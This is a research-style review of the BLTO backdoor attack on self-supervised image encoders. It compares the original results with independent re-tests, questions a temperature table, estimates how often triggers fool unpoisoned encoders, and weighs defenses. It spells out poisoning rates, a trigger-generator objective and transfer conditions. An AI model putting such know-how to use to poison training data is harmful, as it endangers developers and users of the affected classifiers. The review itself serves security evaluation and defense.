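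So a low temperature should make it harder for triggered pictures to stay together. Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of fixed triggers to this effect of uniformity. They tested BLTO on SimCLR victims at four temperatures, using CIFAR-10. The last column comes from the invented example.

| Temperature | Clean accuracy | BLTO's ASR | Share of the push on poisoned negatives (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
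| 0.1 | 90.38% | 10.18% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 89.97% | 12.22% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 90.07% | 26.81% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 90.14% | 81.92% | 3% |

The direction fits the theory, but the location of the jump fits less well, because the ASR rises by 55 points between 0.5 and 0.8, where the example hardly changes. This is only a weak reason to doubt the theory, since the example uses invented similarities and the real ones could be quite different.

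A bigger problem is that BLTO's ASR on SimCLR is 91.27 percent in the main test, which is higher than any score in the temperature table. The paper's tables for batch size and learning rate mark the default value and repeat this result. The temperature table marks no default, and the paper doesn't state which temperature the main test used.

The BLTO paper does give a temperature of 0.2 for a preliminary experiment, in which BLTO did much better than CTRL and the patch attack. According to the temperature table, BLTO should have performed close to chance at that temperature. Sun and colleagues also took their SimCLR implementation from the CTRL code, and the CTRL paper lists a temperature of 0.5, for which the table gives 26.81 percent.

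If the table is right, the main test must have used some other temperature, probably above 0.8, and the 0.2 in the appendix must be a mistake or apply to a different run. If the main test used 0.2 or 0.5, something is wrong with the table. Its runs may have used a different trigger or changed another setting along with the temperature.

An error in the table seems more likely. The same appendix contains the MoCo table, where numbers were apparently copied by mistake. Later re-tests also put BLTO above 90 percent on SimCLR, although Chen and colleagues don't list the temperature. BLTO's trigger usually worked on Chen and colleagues' unpoisoned CIFAR-10 encoders too, so a low temperature couldn't reduce its success rate to chance just by weakening the link between poison and target class. It would also have to stop the encoder from confusing triggered pictures with trucks, which it usually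 does even without poisoning.

None of this is conclusive, and the released code may show which temperature the main test used. Retraining SimCLR victims at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 would settle the question on CIFAR-10 with little compute, especially with an unpoisoned encoder at each temperature for comparison.

If the table turns out to be right, it would matter more than any of the published transfer results. Developers commonly choose temperatures between 0.1 and 0.5, and in that range BLTO would fail on most pictures. BLTO would then transfer to SimCLR only at unusually high temperatures. Developers could protect a SimCLR encoder by changing just the temperature, with little loss of clean accuracy, which varied by only 0.4 points across the table. This wouldn't protect BYOL or SimSiam, whose losses have no temperature.

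### Batch size, learning rate and training length

Sun and colleagues found that the other settings they varied made little difference to BLTO. They trained SimCLR victims with half and double the default batch size, and with half and double the default learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | BLTO's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Default (batch size 512) | 90.10% | 91.27% |
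| Batch size 256 | 86.05% | 90.88% |
| Batch size 1,024 | 90.85% | 89.39% |
| Half the learning rate | 88.05% | 91.80% |
| Double the learning rate | 88.76% | 92.54% |

Changing the batch size never moved the attack success rate by more than 2 points. The paper gives one result per setting, so differences this small could easily be noise. The tests cover only a fourfold range around the attacker's own batch size of 512, whereas large training runs use batches of several thousand images.

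Batch size matters somewhat more for CTRL. Li and colleagues varied it from 128 to 512 and found that the largest batches generally helped the attack. They suggest that having more pairs in a batch strengthens the trigger's association with the target class. Below 512, the effect differed between SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam.

The evidence on training length is mixed. In tests by Chen and colleagues, CorruptEncoder's early success often faded as training continued, and its final score with BYOL on ImageNet-100 was only 20.4 percent. They saw a similar decline for CTRL on CIFAR-10, and suspect that pushing the representations of different images apart gradually weakens the link between trigger and target.

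Li and colleagues found no such collapse when they extended CTRL's training from 600 to 1,000 epochs. With SimCLR, clean accuracy rose from 80.52 to 83.94 percent and the ASR stayed above 75 percent. With BYOL, the ASR dipped slightly and then held above 80 percent. Both findings could be right if the decline happens before epoch 600 or depends on the blur that Chen and colleagues normally use.

A late decline would also make an attack's score depend on when someone measures it. By default, Chen and colleagues report the ASR at the end of training rather than at its peak. This is fairer because a developer will normally use the finished encoder. BLTO may not fade in the same way, since Dai and colleagues found that its ASR converged after 500 epochs.

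### Do better encoders resist triggers?

Sun and colleagues' explanation for CTRL's low score suggests that more accurate encoders are harder to backdoor, but the other results don't support this as a general rule.

Chen and colleagues trained two SimCLR victims with almost the same accuracy, 72.4 and 69.1 percent, but CTRL's ASR was 22.0 percent on one and 81.1 percent on the other. Both were less accurate than the original CTRL victim.

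Blur weakened CTRL whether it raised or lowered the encoder's clean accuracy, so the protection does not depend on higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, blur raised clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points and lowered the ASR with all four methods. On ImageNet-100, the CTRL victim that Sun and colleagues trained with blur was 2.6 points less accurate than the one trained without it, and the attack's success rate still fell to chance.

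BLTO's ASR shows no sign of rising or falling with clean accuracy. When batch size and learning rate were changed, clean accuracy ranged from 86 to 91 percent while ASR stayed between 89 and 93 percent. The comparison of eight convolutional networks also showed no pattern, over a wider range of accuracy.

Sun and colleagues may still be right about their own case. Whatever made their SimCLR encoder 9 points more accurate could also have weakened CTRL. To test this, someone would have to start from the original CTRL settings and change them one at a time, keeping the trigger's strength fixed.

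The developer's later choices can also raise accuracy, with different effects on the attack. Li and colleagues used labeled pictures to compare training only the classifier with retraining the whole encoder as well. Retraining both raised clean accuracy from 81.1 to 84.5 percent and cut CTRL's ASR from 86.3 to 71.7 percent. With a trigger half as strong, the ASR fell by only 2 points. Giving the classifier more labeled pictures also improved accuracy but made the attack more successful, probably because the classifier learned more precisely where the target class lies, and the triggered pictures lie there too.

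## Do independent tests reproduce the reported transfer?

Two other teams have since run BLTO. Both found that it works across training methods on CIFAR-10, as Sun and colleagues reported. On ImageNet-100 both got lower scores, and in one team's test the trigger failed on more than half of the images for two of the four methods. That team blames the augmentations. Using fewer poisoned images is a more likely cause, but too much changed between the tests to be sure.

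### High scores on CIFAR-10, low scores on ImageNet-100

Chen and colleagues ran BLTO as a baseline for their own attack, Noisy Alignment, whose trigger is a visible patch. The table shows their scores for BLTO and the change in percentage points from the original scores.

| Victim's method | CIFAR-10 ASR | Change | ImageNet-100 ASR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 98.7% | +7 | 51.0% | −45 |
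| BYOL | 99.4% | +5 | 77.6% | −22 |
| SimSiam | 99.1% | +14 | 31.6% | −67 |
| MoCo v2 | 99.1% | no original score | 45.1% | no original score |

On CIFAR-10 the trigger did better than in the original test, and the four methods scored within a point of each other. However, BLTO's trigger often works on clean CIFAR-10 encoders, so these scores don't measure how much the victims learned from the poison.

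On ImageNet-100, BLTO's scores were 22 to 67 points lower in the re-test than the original scores, which were all above 96 percent. The methods also differed much more, with BYOL and SimSiam 46 points apart, while the original scores were all within 4 points of each other. This suggests that the original scores were too close to 100 percent to show the differences between methods.

A mismatch between the surrogate's method and the victim's still explains the losses poorly. BLTO's default surrogate uses SimSiam, and the trigger worked least well on SimSiam victims. If Chen and colleagues used a trigger from the default surrogate, their lowest score came from the test where the two methods matched.

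They also report how many triggered pictures the classifier still got right. With SimSiam, 31.6 percent went to the target class and 44.2 percent kept their correct label. Of the pictures that didn't go to the target class, then, about 65 percent kept their correct label, almost the same as the encoder's 65.7 percent accuracy on clean pictures. The same calculation gives 65 percent for MoCo v2 and 73 percent for BYOL, close to their clean accuracies of 68.4 and 72.1 percent. When the trigger failed on these three methods, it apparently had little effect, so it seems too weak for these encoders rather than aimed at the wrong class. SimCLR is the exception, at 43 percent compared with a clean accuracy of 70.1 percent.

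### What else changed on ImageNet-100

| | Original test | Re-test for Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 |
| Blur in the victim's training | No, by default | Yes |
| Training length | Not stated | 300 epochs |
| Classifier | Nearest-neighbor | Linear |
| Target class | Nautilus | Not stated for BLTO |
| Poisoned pictures | 1,300 | About 650 |
| Trigger generator | Tuned on SimSiam with a ResNet-34 | Not stated |

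The victim's network probably matters little. On CIFAR-10, BLTO's ASR differed by less than a point between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

Training length is also a weak explanation. At the listed batch size of 512, 300 epochs on ImageNet-100 amount to about 76,000 training steps. The CIFAR-10 victim models, on which BLTO reached 99 percent, were trained for about 29,000.

The effect of the classifier is harder to guess. A nearest-neighbor classifier uses only the closest labeled pictures, while a linear one draws boundaries across the whole space of representations. A tight cluster of triggered pictures near the edge of the target class could count as a success with one and a failure with the other. BLTO still worked with the linear classifier on CIFAR-10. Fitting both classifiers to the same ImageNet-100 encoder would show how much the choice matters and would take little compute.

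The target class and the generator could matter more. Sun and colleagues tested only one target on ImageNet-100, the nautilus, and some classes may be much easier to imitate than others. The two teams may also have used different sets of a hundred classes. Sun and colleagues describe theirs as a random selection from ImageNet, while Chen and colleagues took a list from the paper on the patch attack. If that list doesn't include the nautilus, Chen and colleagues had to choose another target and tune a new generator for it. BLTO's optimization can get stuck in a poor solution, and a single poor generator could lower all four scores.

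Chen and colleagues don't say whether they used a released BLTO generator or tuned one, or which surrogate it came from. For CorruptEncoder, another of their baselines, they report using the official reference pictures and testing the improved version of the attack.

The victims' encoders in the re-test were also less accurate on clean pictures than the originals, by about 1 point for SimCLR, 6 for BYOL and 8 for SimSiam. These drops don't match the losses in ASR, because SimCLR's ASR fell twice as much as BYOL's.

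The BYOL encoders also differed unexpectedly in their accuracy on clean images. The one trained on BLTO's poison reached 72.1 percent, while those trained on the patch attack's or Noisy Alignment's poison reached about 80 percent. In the original test, BLTO's poison lowered BYOL's accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Either the poison did much more damage this time, or something besides the attack differed between the BYOL runs.

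### Half a class instead of a whole one

The two tests also differ in class coverage. Chen and colleagues apparently poisoned half of the target class on both of their datasets.

| Dataset | Pictures in the target class | Poisoned in the original test | Poisoned in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | About 2,500 (50%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 500 (100%) | Not tested |
| ImageNet-100 | About 1,300 | 1,300 (about 100%) | About 650 (50%) |

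For CIFAR-10, 2,500 poisoned pictures is almost certainly the right figure, although the stated poisoning rate of 0.5 percent would mean only 250. Noisy Alignment's ASR kept rising until around 1,000 reference pictures. Each poisoned picture contains one reference, so an attack with 250 poisoned pictures could not have used that many. Another Noisy Alignment test used several target classes at once and kept the poisoned share of each class at 50 percent, which would be 2,500 pictures on CIFAR-10.

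The re-test had half the original test's class coverage on ImageNet-100 and five times its coverage on CIFAR-10. The ASR fell on ImageNet-100 and rose on CIFAR-10 for every method that both teams tested. Blur and the linear classifier were new on both datasets, so they don't explain this pattern as easily as the change in class coverage does.

Coverage could plausibly have such an effect. If the attacker poisons only half of the nautilus images, the encoder can learn what a nautilus looks like from the other 650 or so, whereas poisoning all of them leaves no clean examples. In the original tests of the patch attack on MoCo v2, halving the coverage cut the number of successful attacks by about three quarters.

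But coverage alone doesn't predict how well an attack works. In the original tests, BLTO did about as well with a tenth of the class poisoned on CIFAR-10 as with the whole class on CIFAR-100. Its trigger may have needed little poison on CIFAR-10 because it already resembled a truck. If so, the extra poison in the re-test probably contributed little to the 99 percent result.

Neither team varied BLTO's coverage on ImageNet-100. Sun and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for a BYOL victim on CIFAR-10 and found that a higher rate gave a higher ASR. Chen and colleagues varied the rate only for Noisy Alignment and the patch attack. Repeating the original ImageNet-100 test with 650 poisoned nautilus images instead of 1,300 would directly measure the effect of coverage.

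### A second re-test

Dai and colleagues stayed closer to the original CIFAR-10 test. They used the same 1 percent poisoning rate, truck target and ResNet-18 victims, but trained for 600 epochs. BLTO's ASR was 90.8 percent on SimCLR, 92.8 percent on BYOL and above 90 percent on SimSiam and MoCo v2. The attack worked even though their encoders classified only 76 to 84 percent of clean pictures correctly, compared with about 90 percent in the original test, so BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 doesn't seem to depend on one team's training code.

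On ImageNet-100, the ASR was about 10 percent lower than on CIFAR-10, or a little above 80 percent. That is roughly 14 to 18 points below the original scores, a much smaller loss than most in the other re-test. Dai and colleagues show a nautilus as their example of a poisoned picture and write that they followed the original set-ups when making the poison, so they probably used the original target class and poisoned all of it. This fits the idea that lower coverage or a different target class weakened the attack in the other re-test.

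The comparison is loose because their ImageNet-100 encoders were poor. The four trained on BLTO's poison classified 33 to 51 percent of clean pictures correctly, while those in the other two tests reached 66 to 78 percent. The ASR also fluctuated considerably during training. Chen and colleagues normally report a single score from the end of training, which could be well above or below the average of the last few epochs.

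Dai and colleagues suspect that BLTO's generator is also harder to optimize on more complex images, such as those in ImageNet-100. They compared poisoned images with their originals using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. BLTO's images scored 0.95 on CIFAR-10 but 0.83 on ImageNet-100, so the trigger was more noticeable on ImageNet-100, even though it was less effective there.

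Some of Dai and colleagues' other figures are hard to reconcile with these success rates. They want to use backdoors as watermarks, hidden marks that let the owner of a dataset show that someone trained on it, so they measured how similar a classifier's outputs are for different triggered pictures. When the output is just a label, their formula gives the share of picture pairs that receive the same label.

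If 90 percent of triggered pictures are classified as trucks, two picked at random should share a label at least 81 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for clean pictures from the other nine classes. The difference should be at least 70 points, but the reported differences on CIFAR-10 are 11 to 17 points. On ImageNet-100, an attack success rate of 80 percent should produce a difference of about 60 points, but the reported differences range from +2 to −20.

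Dai and colleagues suggest that labels are too coarse to capture how the triggered pictures cluster, but this doesn't resolve the conflict, because the ASR is itself a count of labels. They measured the label similarity after fine-tuning on a labeled fifth of the data, and the fine-tuning may have removed much of the backdoor. If so, BLTO transfers to the encoder, but a developer's classifier may be much less vulnerable than we would expect from the main scores.

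The label figures could also contain an error. A difference of −20 points would mean that clean pictures from many classes shared a label at least a fifth of the time. Reporting the ASR before and after fine-tuning would show which explanation is right.

### Are invisible triggers too fragile?

Chen and colleagues attribute BLTO's drop on ImageNet-100 to its invisible trigger, which they consider especially sensitive to augmentations. They have good evidence of this for CTRL, but several results count against it for BLTO.

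In the original ImageNet-100 test, BLTO reached 99 percent on a SimSiam victim trained with blur. In the re-test, it reached only 32 percent on a SimSiam victim also trained with blur. Blur alone can't explain the drop, unless the re-test's generator was much less robust to it.

Augmentations also can't easily explain the 46-point gap between BYOL and SimSiam. In the settings that Chen and colleagues list, both methods use the same cropping, flipping, color changes and blur, and their augmentations differ only in the share of views turned gray, which is 10 percent for BYOL and 20 percent for SimSiam.

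Picture size also matters. The re-test's strongest blur is 2 pixels wide, which is 6 percent of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture but less than 1 percent of the width of an ImageNet-100 picture at the usual 224 pixels. A trigger made of large shapes, like the one Sun and colleagues describe, should survive this blur better on ImageNet-100. The explanation would be more plausible if the re-test's trigger consisted mostly of fine detail, but nobody seems to have checked this.

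A visible trigger didn't guarantee a better result. Across the four methods on ImageNet-100, BLTO averaged 51.3 percent in the re-test, the colored patch 51.6 percent and CorruptEncoder, which also uses a visible patch, 35.9 percent. Noisy Alignment averaged 79.5 percent, but it uses the same kind of colored patch as the patch attack, so its lead probably comes from how it builds the poisoned pictures rather than from a visible trigger. The other two visible attacks had no clear advantage over BLTO, which suggests that invisibility isn't BLTO's main problem.

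Augmentations may still have contributed, since a surrogate trained without blur could produce a trigger that blur destroys. But the re-test doesn't particularly favor this explanation over lower coverage, a harder target class or a poor generator.

### A rival attack in the same comparison

Chen and colleagues were promoting their own attack, Noisy Alignment, so they had less reason than BLTO's developers to look for settings where BLTO works well. They write that Noisy Alignment consistently achieves the best ASR across datasets and methods, but this is wrong on the raw scores. BLTO beat it on all four CIFAR-10 victims, by 13 to 27 points, and on the BYOL victim on ImageNet-100, by 6 points. Noisy Alignment leads in those cases only after the scores are adjusted for how often BLTO's trigger works on clean encoders.

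Sun and colleagues had the opposite incentive. In their ImageNet-100 tests, BLTO beat the colored patch by 85 to 90 points, but in the re-test the two attacks were about equal on average. The gap closed partly because BLTO did worse and partly because the patch did better. The patch scored between 6 and 14 percent in the original comparison and between 34 and 70 percent in the re-test, which used half as many poisoned pictures as the original BLTO attack. Each team may have put more work into its own attack than into the baselines.

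Dai and colleagues had no attack of their own to promote, and their results make deliberate handicapping look less likely. On ImageNet-100, they measured an ASR close to 100 percent for Noisy Alignment on SimCLR and BYOL, whereas Chen and colleagues, who designed the attack, had reported only 64.8 and 71.4 percent. Dai and colleagues may have scored higher there because they used more poison, but they also scored higher on CIFAR-10 with about a fifth as much poison as Chen and colleagues. Two teams can therefore differ by about 30 points on the same attack and training method without either having a reason to make the attack look weak. BLTO's 22-point loss on BYOL is within that range, but its losses on SimCLR and especially SimSiam are larger.

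## How often does the trigger work on an encoder that was never poisoned?

On CIFAR-10, BLTO's trigger seems to work most of the time even if the encoder never saw a poisoned image. Chen and colleagues put its attack success rate at 80 to 90 percent "even without backdoor training". The rate seems to be much lower on ImageNet-100, though their paper doesn't state it directly.

A trigger that fools clean encoders is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to a picture that an attacker has tuned to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Such an attack needs no access to the training data. In the narrow sense, a perturbation is universal if the same pattern works on nearly any picture. BLTO's generator makes a slightly different pattern for each picture, but the attacker tunes the generator only once, so its perturbations are universal in the broader sense that one tuning works for nearly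 any picture.

Suppose a trigger tuned on a SimSiam surrogate reaches an ASR of 90 percent on a poisoned BYOL victim. If the same trigger reaches only 10 percent on a BYOL encoder trained without the poison, the victim must have learned to link the trigger to the target class, and the poisoning has transferred. If it reaches 88 percent on the clean encoder, the perturbation has transferred and the poisoning has added almost nothing. The ASR on the poisoned victim is 90 percent in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring the ASR on the clean encoder as well.

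### What the normalized scores imply

Chen and colleagues attribute the high clean-encoder rate to strong features of the target class in BLTO's images. They also report scores normalized to correct for this, but don't give the formula. The simplest reading is that they subtracted the clean-encoder rate from the ASR. For MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, the ASR is 99.1 percent and the normalized score is 13.1, so the clean-encoder rate would be 86.0 percent. The last two columns of the table are calculated on this assumption, and the last one is explained below.

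| Dataset | Victim's method | Normalized score | Implied clean-encoder rate | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 13.1 | 86.0% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 9.1 | 90.3% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 17.7 | 81.4% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 15.6 | 83.1% | 92% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 34.0 | 11.1% | 38% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 47.1 | 30.5% | 68% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 23.1 | 8.5% | 25% |
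| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 33.8 | 17.2% | 41% |

The implied clean-encoder rates on CIFAR-10 run from 81 to 90 percent, which matches the range in the text. Dividing the ASR by the clean-encoder rate would instead imply clean-encoder rates between 6 and 11 percent, which does not match.

Chen and colleagues may instead have subtracted the clean-encoder rate from the ASR and divided the result by the ASR, which gives the share of successes that needed the poison. This formula fits just as well. On CIFAR-10 it makes almost no difference, because the ASR is close to 100 percent. On ImageNet-100 it would put the clean-encoder rates at 24 to 41 percent instead of 9 to 31. The CIFAR-10 rates are therefore fairly secure, but the ImageNet-100 rates depend on which formula was used. Their released code may show which one it was.

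On ImageNet-100, with either formula, the trigger works best on clean BYOL encoders and worst on clean SimSiam encoders, and the poison also adds most to BYOL and least to SimSiam. One would expect this if an encoder that already represents the trigger as somewhat similar to the target class needs to learn less from the poison. But the pattern comes from only four victims, and BYOL may be easier to attack with or without poisoning.

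### Points gained and headroom gained

Subtracting the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned encoder from its success rate on a poisoned one gives the poison's effect. On CIFAR-10, the poison sends only 9 to 18 more of every 100 triggered pictures to the target class, so a developer who found and removed all the poisoned training pictures would prevent few of the wrong answers.

Subtraction is a poor guide to whether the victim learned anything, because a trigger that already works on 86 percent of pictures can gain at most 14 points. A better measure for this purpose is the share of the remaining headroom that the poison gained. If $c$ is the clean-encoder rate, then for MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10

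$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-c}{100-c} = \frac{99.1-86.0}{100-86.0} = \frac{13.1}{14.0} \approx 94\%$$

Poisoning therefore made the trigger work on nearly all the images where it would otherwise have failed. The poisoned encoders probably learned to associate the trigger with the target class on CIFAR-10, even though the attack would have mostly succeeded without this.

The association may still have been weak, because many of the remaining pictures may already have been so close to the target class that a slight push was enough. The share is also sensitive to small changes in the ASR when few pictures remain. For BYOL on CIFAR-10, a one-point change in the ASR would move the share by about ten points.

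The choice of measure also affects which attack looks better. On clean CIFAR-10 encoders, Chen and colleagues report success rates of 8 to 9 percent for a trigger they don't name. If this was the colored patch that Noisy Alignment uses, Noisy Alignment gained about 68 points on MoCo v2, compared with BLTO's 13, but BLTO gained 94 percent of its headroom, compared with Noisy Alignment's 74 percent. On ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment leads on all four methods by both measures.

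### The near-chance scores in the original paper

Sun and colleagues reported only chance-level scores for encoders without a backdoor, about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. If the test images carried BLTO's trigger, these scores contradict Chen and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10, which was more than 70 points higher.

The pictures probably carried no trigger, or one with almost no effect. The clean SimCLR encoder classified 90.36 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. If its errors were spread evenly, it would label about 1 percent of the non-truck pictures as trucks. But a tenth of the test pictures are trucks, so it would label about 10 percent of the whole test set as trucks, which is what the paper reports. The same reasoning gives about 1 percent for the other two datasets, where the target class makes up a hundredth of the test pictures.

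The table also gives only one score per clean encoder, although it compares three attacks, each with its own trigger. A proper control would need a separate score for each trigger.

A defense test by Sun and colleagues suggests that BLTO's trigger works without a backdoor. They used distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce the poisoned encoder's outputs on clean pictures. The new network never trains on the trigger, so it has little chance to learn the backdoor. Distillation with the full clean CIFAR-10 training set lowered BLTO's ASR only from 90.33 to 81.08 percent. When Chen and colleagues used distillation against Noisy Alignment, with a quarter of the clean data or less, the ASR fell below 1 percent.

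If distillation removes learned associations this well, most of BLTO's remaining 81 percent success rate probably comes from the trigger itself. That rate is also close to those implied for clean encoders. However, the distilled network learned from a poisoned one and may have inherited part of the backdoor.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the trigger works less well without poisoning. Sun and colleagues found that the ASR on a BYOL victim rose with the poisoning rate, but it would have had little room to rise if the trigger already worked on 90 percent of pictures without any poison. The experiment lacked a control victim with a poisoning rate of zero. If the paper's doubtful temperature table is right, BLTO's trigger was close to useless on some SimCLR encoders even after poisoning.

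The two teams may also have tested different triggers. Sun and colleagues took their generator's design from the public code for TTP, a method for making targeted perturbations that transfer between models. Chen and colleagues don't say where their generator came from or how much it could change colors. A limit above the original 8 steps could explain part of the disagreement, since Sun and colleagues found that stronger triggers had a higher ASR. Running the original paper's generator on clean SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam encoders would settle most of the disagreement without any tuning.

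### How perturbations transfer without poison

Research on adversarial perturbations makes it plausible that a trigger would often work on an encoder that was never poisoned. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which attacks publicly downloadable encoders. The attacker knows neither the encoder's training data nor the task its users will build on it. A generator produces a single pattern, tuned to push images' representations far from their original positions and to change the images' fine texture. The pattern changes no color value by more than 10 steps. Any wrong answer counts as a success, which makes the task easier than BLTO's.

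Zhou and colleagues tested transfer between six self-supervised methods, using a classifier for traffic signs. When all the encoders had trained on ImageNet, the average ASR was 69.8 percent if the attacker's and victim's encoders used the same method and 63.6 percent if they used different ones. Changing the training data made a larger difference, with the average across all 36 pairs of methods falling from 64.6 percent when both encoders had trained on ImageNet to 51.7 percent when the attacker's had trained on CIFAR-10 and the victim's on ImageNet. BLTO's ASR stayed above 91 percent when Sun and colleagues mixed CIFAR-100 into the victim's training data, but the poisoned pictures still came from CIFAR-10, the dataset used to tune the trigger.

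A newer attack aims for a particular wrong answer, as BLTO does. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, choose one picture of the class they want, such as a sheep, and tune a generator to give every other picture the same representation. The generator $G$ minimizes

$$\alpha\,\|E(x+G(x)) - E(x_t)\|_2 + \|G(x)\|_2$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $x$ an ordinary picture, $x_t$ the chosen picture, and $\alpha$ a constant that they set to 2. The left-hand term pulls the representations together, and the right-hand term keeps the change small. This is close to BLTO's outer step, except that the encoder stays frozen and nobody poisons anything.

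When Lei and colleagues tuned the generator on the encoder they attacked, it sent practically every CIFAR-10 picture to the chosen class, for all ten training methods. They then tuned generators on four encoders and tried each on encoders trained with eight other methods. The average over these 32 mismatched tests is 73 percent. (The averages in the paper, from 61 to 83 percent, include the matched tests.)

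Individual results varied widely. A generator tuned on a SimCLR encoder reached 98 percent on MoCo v2+ but 20 percent on VIbCReg, a method that avoids collapse by making the encoder's output numbers less redundant. A generator tuned on a SwAV encoder reached 4 percent on VIbCReg.

Lei and colleagues attribute the transfer to semantic features that different training methods share. This fits the pairs with strong transfer, but the pairs with weak transfer show that the overlap is far from complete. The transfer tests include neither BYOL nor SimSiam, so they don't cover the pairs that matter most for BLTO.

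When the training method changed, AdvEncoder lost 6 points and the targeted attack lost 27, while BLTO lost about 1 in Sun and colleagues' nine pairs. BLTO's trigger may be less specific to one encoder because the attacker tunes it against a surrogate that keeps changing. Poisoning may also make up for a real loss in the trigger's effect. If the perturbation alone worked on 60 percent of pictures on one victim and 85 percent on another, poisoning could bring both above 90. Testing the same nine pairs on clean encoders would show which explanation is right.

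BLTO's generator may also help explain why it works on clean encoders. Lei and colleagues replaced their own generator with one fixed pattern tuned for the same purpose. Across seven encoders, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from nearly 100 to 35 percent, and on a dataset of animal photographs it fell to 9 percent. Unlike a fixed pattern, a generator can adapt the perturbation to each picture's content.

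Fixed patterns can still transfer widely, according to *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025). This study of CLIP encoders reports a single perturbation that works across different images, kinds of image, encoders and tasks, without access to the victim model.

The training recipe also affects how easily a perturbation fools a clean encoder. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked seven public self-supervised encoders trained on ImageNet. Universal perturbations removed 38 percent of MoCo v3's accuracy and 50 percent of SwAV's, the same share as for a network trained with labels. In a separate comparison, the original MoCo lost 77 percent and MoCo v2 lost 39 percent. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to a small extra network that MoCo v2 uses during training.

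These attacks only tried to cause mistakes, so we can't use the figures to predict how often a picture would be classified as a chosen class. They suggest that two encoders trained with nominally similar methods can have very different clean-encoder rates. The control therefore has to use the victim's own training recipe, and subtracting one team's clean-encoder rate from another team's ASR could be badly misleading.

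### The risk that remains for a developer

If the implied rates are right, removing every poisoned picture from CIFAR-10 would lower BLTO's ASR from about 99 percent to between 81 and 90 percent. Doing the same on ImageNet-100 would lower it more, from between 32 and 78 percent to between 9 and 31 percent, or up to 41 percent with the alternative formula.

Backdoor detectors have the same limitation as data cleaning. Sun and colleagues ran two detectors on BLTO's victim encoders and got anomaly scores of 1.34 and 1.56, below the alarm threshold of 2. They take this as evidence that the attack is stealthy. But if the trigger relies mainly on features that any good encoder learns, there may be little for the detectors to find.

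With or without poisoning, the attacker must alter the images that the finished system receives. A developer who controls the cameras and the path from them to the classifier is therefore much safer than one who accepts uploads from strangers. Publishing the encoder increases the risk because an attacker can then tune a perturbation directly on it, without a surrogate or transfer. Keeping the encoder private removes this advantage, but the mismatched tests show that it doesn't reliably stop the attack.

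Fine-tuning the encoder for a new task does little to stop these attacks. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders together with their classifiers on STL-10, then attacked the resulting models with their generators. The average success rate was above 99 percent for five encoders and 84 percent for the sixth. Lei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning hardly changes a fully trained encoder. Zhou and colleagues also found that AdvEncoder still worked well after full fine-tuning.

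Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed pictures so that it learns to resist them, had a slight effect on AdvEncoder's perturbations, but stronger perturbations overcame it. Against BLTO, a related defense called I-BAU did better than pruning or distillation. It lowered the ASR from 90.33 to 56.87 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 90.97 to 80.26 percent. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes a defense meant to lose less accuracy, and it describes attacks of this kind as a significant security risk because they work regardless of the downstream task.

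Developers can't test an attacker's trigger in advance, but they can tune a targeted generator on their own encoder and measure how often it succeeds. That success rate is a rough upper limit for perturbations of the same strength, since an attacker with only a surrogate will usually do worse. Measuring what poisoned training data might add requires comparing poisoned and clean encoders.

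## How well do surrogate tests predict the risk to an unknown training run?

A trigger that works on the attacker's surrogate will probably also work on some encoders that other people train, but its score on the surrogate poorly predicts how often it will. Within one team's experiments, the surrogate score was off by about 7 points on average. Scores from different teams differ by as much as 67 points, and one group's own results differ by 56 points under what look like the same settings.

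### What the attacker doesn't know, and what the tests keep fixed

Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's training. But their default victim uses the same method and type of network as the surrogate, and their other tests change only one or two things at a time. In the table below, "alone" means that nothing else differs between the surrogate and victim except blur, which was normally used in training only the surrogate.

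| Factor | Did BLTO's tests vary it? | What they tried |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Alone | SimCLR and BYOL (the MoCo figures are unreliable) |
| Blur | Alone | With and without |
| Downstream dataset | Alone, and with the method | STL-10 |
| Network | With the method | Seven other convolutional networks, one transformer |
| Batch size, learning rate, temperature | With the method | Two to four values of each |
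| Poisoning rate | With the method | Several rates on a BYOL victim |
| Unrelated pictures in the training set | Apparently with the method | CIFAR-100 mixed into CIFAR-10 |
| Cropping, flipping and color changes | Never | |
| Image size in training | Never | |
| Pictures used to tune the trigger | Never | |
| Source of the reference images | Never | |
| Target class within one dataset | Never | |

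No test changed the self-supervised method, architecture and dataset all at once, although an attacker who knew nothing about the victim's training run would probably guess all three wrong.

Some factors that the attacker supposedly can't know never varied. For example, the reference images always came from the victim's own training set. The attacker does choose the target class, but with only one class tested per dataset, there is no way to tell whether trucks and nautiluses are typical targets or unusually easy ones.

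The attacker also can't fully control the poisoning rate, because it depends on how many other pictures the victim collects. The 500 poisoned pictures that make up 1 percent of CIFAR-10 would be 0.01 percent of a collection of 5 million.

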